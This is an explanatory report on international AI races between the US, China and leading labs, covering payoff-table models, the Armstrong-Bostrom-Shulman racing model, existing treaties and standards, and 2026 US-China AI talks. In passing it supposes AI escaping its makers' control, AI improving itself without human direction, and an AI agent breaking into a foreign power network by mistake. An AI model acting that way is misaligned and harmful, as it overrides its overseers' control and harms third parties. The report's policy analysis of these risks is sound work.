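# International AI races without common global standards: theory and evidence

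## What an AI race is

An artificial intelligence (AI) race is a contest in which developers or states gain from being ahead of a rival, so each one's pace depends on the other's. People use the phrase mostly for the rivalry between the United States and China and the rivalry among companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No safety rule binds every contestant, and haste could harm people who have no stake in who wins. The feared harms include chatbots that mislead their users, new weapons in the wrong hands and, at the extreme, AI that its makers can no longer control.

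Some competitors in the AI race say they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be so hard.

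### The main competitors in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, which compete as hard with one another as with the Americans. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have their own model families. The race also involves the two governments. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but observers disagree about whether Beijing has the same goal.

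The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models were behind proprietary models by finding when a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only publicly released models, and the companies may have had better ones in private earlier.

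Government testers have found larger gaps. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's July model well below the newest frontier systems at cyber tasks. The models and tests differ, so the numbers do not show that China halved its lag between April and December. On any of these measures, though, the capability gap (the distance between the leader and its nearest rival) is small. A leader that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead if its followers kept advancing at the same rate.

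### How a race differs from ordinary competition

In a race, unlike in ordinary competition, much of the reward depends on the order of arrival. The first developer to reach a new capability may take the customers, attract scarce researchers and shape the technical standards that everyone else must then follow. Two bakeries on the same street also respond to each other's price cuts, but both can stay in business for decades, and it hardly matters which opened first.

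An AI race differs from ordinary commercial competition in degree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who had seen car and chemical makers release harmful products under competitive pressure, and who suspected that the pressure would be stronger in AI "given the winner-take-all dynamics". This is only one participant's suspicion, and the short lag of Chinese developers gives some reason to doubt that the winner has taken all so far. But developers who expect a winner-take-all prize will hurry even if there isn't one.

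A race can also turn into a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower safety or regulation step by step in response to one another. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this happens when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. Rivals may hurry and still keep up their safety work if it takes little time or if their customers insist on it.

The nature of an AI race depends largely on what the winner would gain. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. A company competing for revenue can lose one round and come back with its next product, but a state seeking military or political advantage may fear a defeat from which it cannot recover.

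In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, from the pursuit of a general technological lead over China, which was the dominant aim in US politics when they wrote. In their view, a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would then have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual increase, and undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If AI instead spreads through economies as electricity did, a state can do well by adopting it widely without being first to invent it. They concede that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from most civilian development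 because it would need the largest data centres. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect.

### Externality and equilibrium

Economists call a cost an externality when one party's action imposes it on others, so that the party leaves it out of its own calculation. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, while the towns downstream bear the damage. An AI developer usually bears part of the damage itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of control over a superintelligence as a "public cost", because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Suppose that launching a system brings one country a gain of 20 and causes an expected damage of 100, spread evenly over ten countries, including the one that launches it. That country counts only its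 own share of the damage, 10, and goes ahead, although the ten countries together have an expected net loss of 80.

Even a country with no rival would ignore the other nine in this way. Rivalry adds another reason to go ahead, because holding back would let a rival take the prize.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Once both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone, so the game has two equilibria, one for each shop. The theory identifies which outcomes are stable but not which one the friends will end up in, and a stable outcome may be bad for everybody.

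### Two payoff tables

In a two-state model, each state chooses between racing and restraint, which means slower development with full safety work. The numbers show how much each state values each outcome, with State 1's payoff first in every cell.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 restrains itself, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. State 1 therefore does better by racing whatever State 2 does, and the same is true for State 2. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is mutual racing, which gives each state 1, although mutual restraint would give each 3. Trust would not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

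Opponents of a pause often reason this way. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Now suppose that racing carries a risk of catastrophe for both states, and that this risk cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
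| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing; if its rival races, it gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. The game has become a trust dilemma (also called a "stag hunt" or "coordination game"), in which each side prefers restraint if the other holds back but races if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, State 1 should hold back if it thinks State 2 is more likely than not to do the same.

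The second table is a simplification, because a shared catastrophe would also harm the restrained rival and two states that race together. Subtracting 2 from their payoffs as well gives the restrained rival −2 and each of the two racers −1. The choices don't change, because 3 is still more than 2 and −1 is more than −2.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, derives when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust dilemma. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both hurry or both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either hurries,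 both lose *c*. Hurrying alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when this gain exceeds *c*, and in a trust dilemma when it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma if *c* is 3.

Once one country hurries, *c* no longer affects the other's decision, because the danger is the same whether or not the other hurries too. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it did add some, a country that held back alone would be slightly safer, and the case for matching a reckless rival would be weaker.

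*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of catastrophe above which the race becomes a trust dilemma. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability must exceed 10 percent; if the two are equal in size, it must exceed 50 percent. One reader objected that leaders may weigh these outcomes by their personal stakes, and someone who hopes that superintelligence will save him from dying of old age has a great deal to gain.

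The dispute over which table describes AI is therefore largely about how large and how likely the catastrophe is compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman favour the trust dilemma for superintelligence, since they expect a race to build it to risk war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. For anyone who thinks those risks are small, the first table still applies. The exchange between Hassabis and Amodei does not settle the dispute. Hassabis's answer, taken literally, fits a trust dilemma, because he would favour stopping if the others stopped. Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because in a trust dilemma each side needs assurance about the other but has no wish to cheat. An answer given on a conference stage also commits the speaker to little.

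### Standards, regulations and treaties

A standard is a written specification of how AI should be built, tested or managed, and it binds only those required to follow it by law or contract. A regulation is a rule that a government issues under its own law and enforces, for instance with fines. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and under international law it binds the states that consent to it.

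Standards, regulations and treaties can all concern the same test, such as one of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Engineers produce a standard when they write down how to run the test. A country makes a regulation when it forbids the sale of models that fail it. Two countries make a treaty when they promise each other to impose that ban, though each will normally still need a regulation at home to make its companies comply.

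A national rule cannot bind a foreign rival because a state's authority to inspect and punish largely ends at its border. Washington can fine a company in California, but it has no right to send inspectors into a laboratory in Hangzhou. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue more generally in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond the sovereign state.

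States have some leverage abroad. They can block foreign products that fail their tests, or withhold supplies, as the United States does by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But a developer can do without a market that blocks its products if it sells elsewhere, and it may be able to replace the supplies a state withholds. Gul reports that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained a model it released in June 2026 entirely on Chinese chips.

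### The claim to be tested

A common rule is a requirement, in any legal form, that binds every competitor. This report examines the claim that without common rules, rivalry makes nations neglect harms they would otherwise prevent.

"Otherwise" is difficult to apply because it requires a comparison with what the same nation would do if it had no rival, or if its rival were under the same rule. Even a sole developer would take some risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist also continues until the added danger outweighs the added profit, so rivalry can explain only the risk taken beyond that point. Governments also neglect harms because they doubt the danger or because an industry has lobbied them effectively. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, but a government that wanted fewer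 rules anyway would have good reason to cite the same risk.

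## Which international AI rules exist and whom they bind

Governments and companies have written many international texts on AI, but none sets common rules for all countries. No AI treaty binds both the United States and China. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on companies from either country, but only for business connected to Europe. Most of the other texts contain voluntary promises or set up forums for discussion.

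Some older law covers both the United States and China. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to make biological weapons, with or without AI. The convention does not require developers to test whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

### Treaties, laws and voluntary commitments

The main civilian instruments differ widely in whom they bind and in what happens to those who ignore them.

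| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Enforcement | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | States that ratify it | AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of member states; no fines | National defence, national security, most research |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that offer or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Bans on some uses; duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover | Military and national security uses, research before sale |
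| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt it or promise it in a contract | A documented system for managing AI risks | Outside auditors can refuse a certificate | Activities that the organisation leaves out of the audit |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No one in law; about twenty companies have signed | Published risk limits, and no release of models that exceed them | None | Details that are commercially sensitive |
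| AI summit declarations (2023–2026) | No one in law | Shared aims | None | Not applicable |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No one | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | None | Military AI |

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention obliges governments to keep their own use of AI within human-rights law and to offer a remedy to people whose rights AI has harmed. The obligation is looser for private companies, because each government may apply the treaty's duties to them or address the risks in another way. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but a state takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. China did not take part in the drafting.

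The EU AI Act applies more widely. It covers anyone who offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. In principle, OpenAI and DeepSeek have the same duties in Europe. Makers of the largest general-purpose models have the strictest duties for such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Makers of these models must test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. (The 7 percent in the table is for banned practices.) The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties.

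A company can escape most of this by keeping a model out of Europe. If a Chinese developer published a dangerous open-weight model, the Commission could fine it but would struggle to collect the money if the company had no European offices, and people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation that follows it has to write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard doesn't set a minimum requirement for models, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same dangerous system. It matters to the AI race mainly because American and Chinese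 experts both sit on the committee responsible for AI standards, one of the few places where the two countries draft detailed AI texts together.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the most demanding promise in the table, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considers intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the risk below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not among the original sixteen. Each company sets its own limit, so a company under pressure can raise it without breaking its promise.

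Governments have signed summit declarations more readily when the declarations required little of them. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. In New Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration based on voluntary cooperation.

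The United Nations General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every member state, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

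### Why Washington and Beijing favour different forums

China wants AI rules to come from bodies that every country can join. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing's stated reason is fairness to developing countries, which have little say when a small group of countries sets the rules.

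China also has more practical reasons. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and Beijing has courted developing countries with offers of technology and training. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, Xi also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation and new institutions in fields such as digital technology and data flows (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). An organisation devoted to sharing AI would also suit China because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

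The Trump administration objects on principle to global bodies governing AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published in July, said that such bodies had favoured burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. IANS reported that Trump told APEC leaders at their November summit that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation".

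Rivalry with China gives the United States another reason to prefer two-party talks. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A government that believes this will be wary of any forum where other states could vote to slow its companies. In two-party talks, other states cannot outvote the United States, and it can discuss accidents with Beijing while continuing to restrict chip exports.

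These reasons may be sincere, but self-interest would lead to the same preferences. The leading country has little reason to give others a say in how fast it develops AI, and the country behind gains from any arrangement that spreads the technology. China's support for universal rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule that hurt its own interests.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

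The two governments have talked directly about AI, and their leaders had met three times in 2026 by early December. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including systems already on sale, so an "SI agreement" may not be about superintelligence in the usual sense.

Before his September talks with Xi in Washington, Trump played down the prospect of new rules. He wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public calls for shared rules are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless Xi wanted rules in principle but not yet.

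At the summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both steps in a one-page statement with few details (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Neither agreement limits what any developer may build or how fast.

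An incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake. Beijing might take this for an attack and retaliate, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent that. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could improve both countries' tests, though neither government would have to make testing mandatory.

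On 17 November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

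Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He conceded that "we didn't get into the definition" of a minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he had told the APEC leaders that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The two statements are compatible only if the guardrails are very weak or restrict something other than AI companies.

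Chinese accounts of the meeting were even more modest. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua presented this as an appeal by Xi and did not mention guardrails. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them, but Xinhua did not connect the plan with AI.

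On 20 November Bessent told CNBC about a more specific commitment by the two presidents, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted several versions of the promise that differ in scope. One covered "any military decisions", while another covered only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a drone could choose and attack a target by itself if a person had approved the wider operation. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, which AsiaOne did not list. He insisted that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

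Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of the interview mentioned a session of the promised dialogue. The November follow-up thus produced an undefined commitment to guardrails and a military pledge known mainly from one American official's description. Both depend heavily on the two leaders' personal relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful about the September agreements, telling the Associated Press that contacts between officials could make the stability last longer. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

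### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit and wants to use it to reach a broader agreement. Before a committee of MPs on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes its four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

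Burnham's main worry was AI that builds better AI without human direction. He read to the committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also reported that Britain's cyber security agency had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks were the more immediate problem, but the four guardrails mostly concern developers of frontier models.

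The guardrail on independent checks goes furthest beyond existing international texts. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, doubted that the companies would agree, noting that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the leading companies had told him that governments needed to intervene, which does not amount to agreeing to admit inspectors.

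The G20 is a promising place to negotiate common AI rules because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But its members decide by consensus, so a single large member can block or weaken a text, and its declarations have no legal force. The United Arab Emirates, which has its own frontier developers, is not a member. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to form without the United States or China, but it would then exclude many of the most important developers.

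The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. G20 leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Britain will put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order is defensible because a British law would do little about developers in California or Hangzhou and might put those in London at a disadvantage. But after Britain has waited a year for a common rule, governments may agree only on another declaration.

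### States outside, exempt activities and missing verification

An AI developer can escape international rules because its government has not joined, because the rules exempt what it is doing, or because no one can check whether it complies. Each gap needs a different remedy.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and some stay out. Those with the strongest AI industries have the most to lose by joining. The EU has partly avoided this problem by requiring companies that sell in Europe to follow its rules, but this has little effect on government laboratories or on developers that earn their money in home markets outside Europe. Wider participation does not always help either, since the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not oblige them to do anything.

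Exemptions can leave gaps in the rules even where every state has joined. The Framework Convention and the AI Act both exclude military AI and most research done before a system reaches its users. Governments wanted to keep control over defence and avoid burdening university laboratories with paperwork. But Burnham's worry about AI that improves itself concerns work inside companies, possibly long before anything goes on sale. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe must do much of its safety work in advance, but one that keeps its best model for its own research outside Europe could stay largely beyond the Act.

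Almost none of these texts provide for verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. The main exception is the Commission's power to examine models, and auditors provide a weaker check on companies that seek an ISO certificate. The Seoul signatories judge their own compliance. The Trump–Xi incident channel depends on honest reporting by the country where the incident happened, which may prefer to hide it. The military pledge would be even harder to check, because an outside observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

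The lack of verification makes restraint less likely even if neither side wants to cheat. In a trust dilemma, a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, and it has little reason to expect this when it cannot see what the rival's laboratories are doing. The inspectors Burnham has in mind could provide some evidence, provided they had access in both countries and each government believed their reports.

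## How the prize for arriving first lowers safety

Most of what developers decide is finer than the choice between racing and restraint in a simple payoff table, such as whether to test a little less or release a month earlier. How much they cut testing or bring forward a release depends on how close the nearest rival is and how much they would lose by coming second. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this decision. A journal version appeared in 2016, and several later models extend the original.

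### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams, which may be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the danger, because the race ends before they build anything.

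A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival's safe win. If any team causes a disaster, every team receives 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hostility, since a company may mind losing only because the winner would take its customers.

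### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. A follower that just manages this wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff. A follower that stays behind can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if

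(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would also be just under 0.3. It can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

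Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point in small steps. Both start out careful, but the follower cuts its precautions to get ahead, and the leader then cuts its own to stay in front. When enmity is 1, this repeats until the follower has no precautions left to cut. The follower never wins, but the threat that it might leads the leader to cut precautions. The leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and not on its skill, so two highly skilled teams that are level take almost no precautions.

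Anthropic's safety policy has a similar condition. The company promises to delay dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### The average risk

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, talent and resources largely decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

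When two teams have an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If µ is 1, the lead averages 1/3, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. If µ is 2, the lead exceeds 1 a quarter of the time, and the leader is then completely safe. In the other three quarters of cases, the lead averages 4/9. Average safety is therefore 1/4 + (3/4 × 4/9), or 7/12, and the risk is 5/12.

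The general formula in the paper gives the same two results. For *n* teams, when µ is at least as large as *e*, the risk is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>).

When capabilities are public, more teams make the race more dangerous because the best team usually has a smaller lead over the next. When µ is 1, going from two teams to five reduces the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the risk from 2/3 to 5/6. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

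### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled two cases in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability. In the second, no team knows any team's capability, because nobody can tell how hard the AI will be to build or which approach will succeed. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1.

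| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care over safety the more capable it is. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, while a weak one has little chance unless it skimps on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

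Now suppose that the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team keeps its capability secret, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.1. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 under secrecy and complete safety when it can see its rival's capability. Information about rivals therefore makes a leader more reckless when its lead is small and more careful when its lead is large.

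The overall effect depends on how often teams are weak and how often they are close. Under secrecy, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the best two teams are close, however strong they are. If µ is 10, both teams are weak enough to take risks under secrecy 4 percent of the time, but they are close enough to take risks with public capabilities 19 percent of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 1.3 percent under secrecy and 9.7 percent when capabilities are public.

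Secrecy can be more dangerous than openness. Under the paper's formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56 percent if each of two teams knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. The warning in the paper's summary that information increases the danger is therefore too general. Extra teams can also reduce the risk under secrecy, because a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With the same enmity and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

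Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 are both completely safe and µ is 2. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.005. But because it already wins half the time, the cut also raises its chance of causing a disaster by about 0.005, so it gains nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this condition. The field is much further from it now because developers can compare released models on public tests, although they can still hide what their unreleased models can do.

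### Luck in races between states

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number *m*, the race's "decisiveness", sets how reliably the higher score wins. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its score. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again *D*/*e*.

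In both models, enmity lowers safety, and states take the least risk when they don't even know their own capabilities. When enmity is high and luck plays little part, public information is more dangerous than secrecy in both models. With more luck, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the change came at an *m* of about 6.

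When luck plays a larger part in the race, states gain less by cutting corners, above all when they are almost level. If they can see each other's progress and a tiny advantage decides the race, each has a strong reason to cut its precautions. Once a tiny advantage hardly improves the odds, both can restore their precautions with little loss to their chances of winning. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they believe they are behind. These states respond more slowly to a change in the odds, and luck sometimes lets them win.

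Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented the rush. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union openly showed its capability by launching the Sputnik satellite, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project he had neglected.

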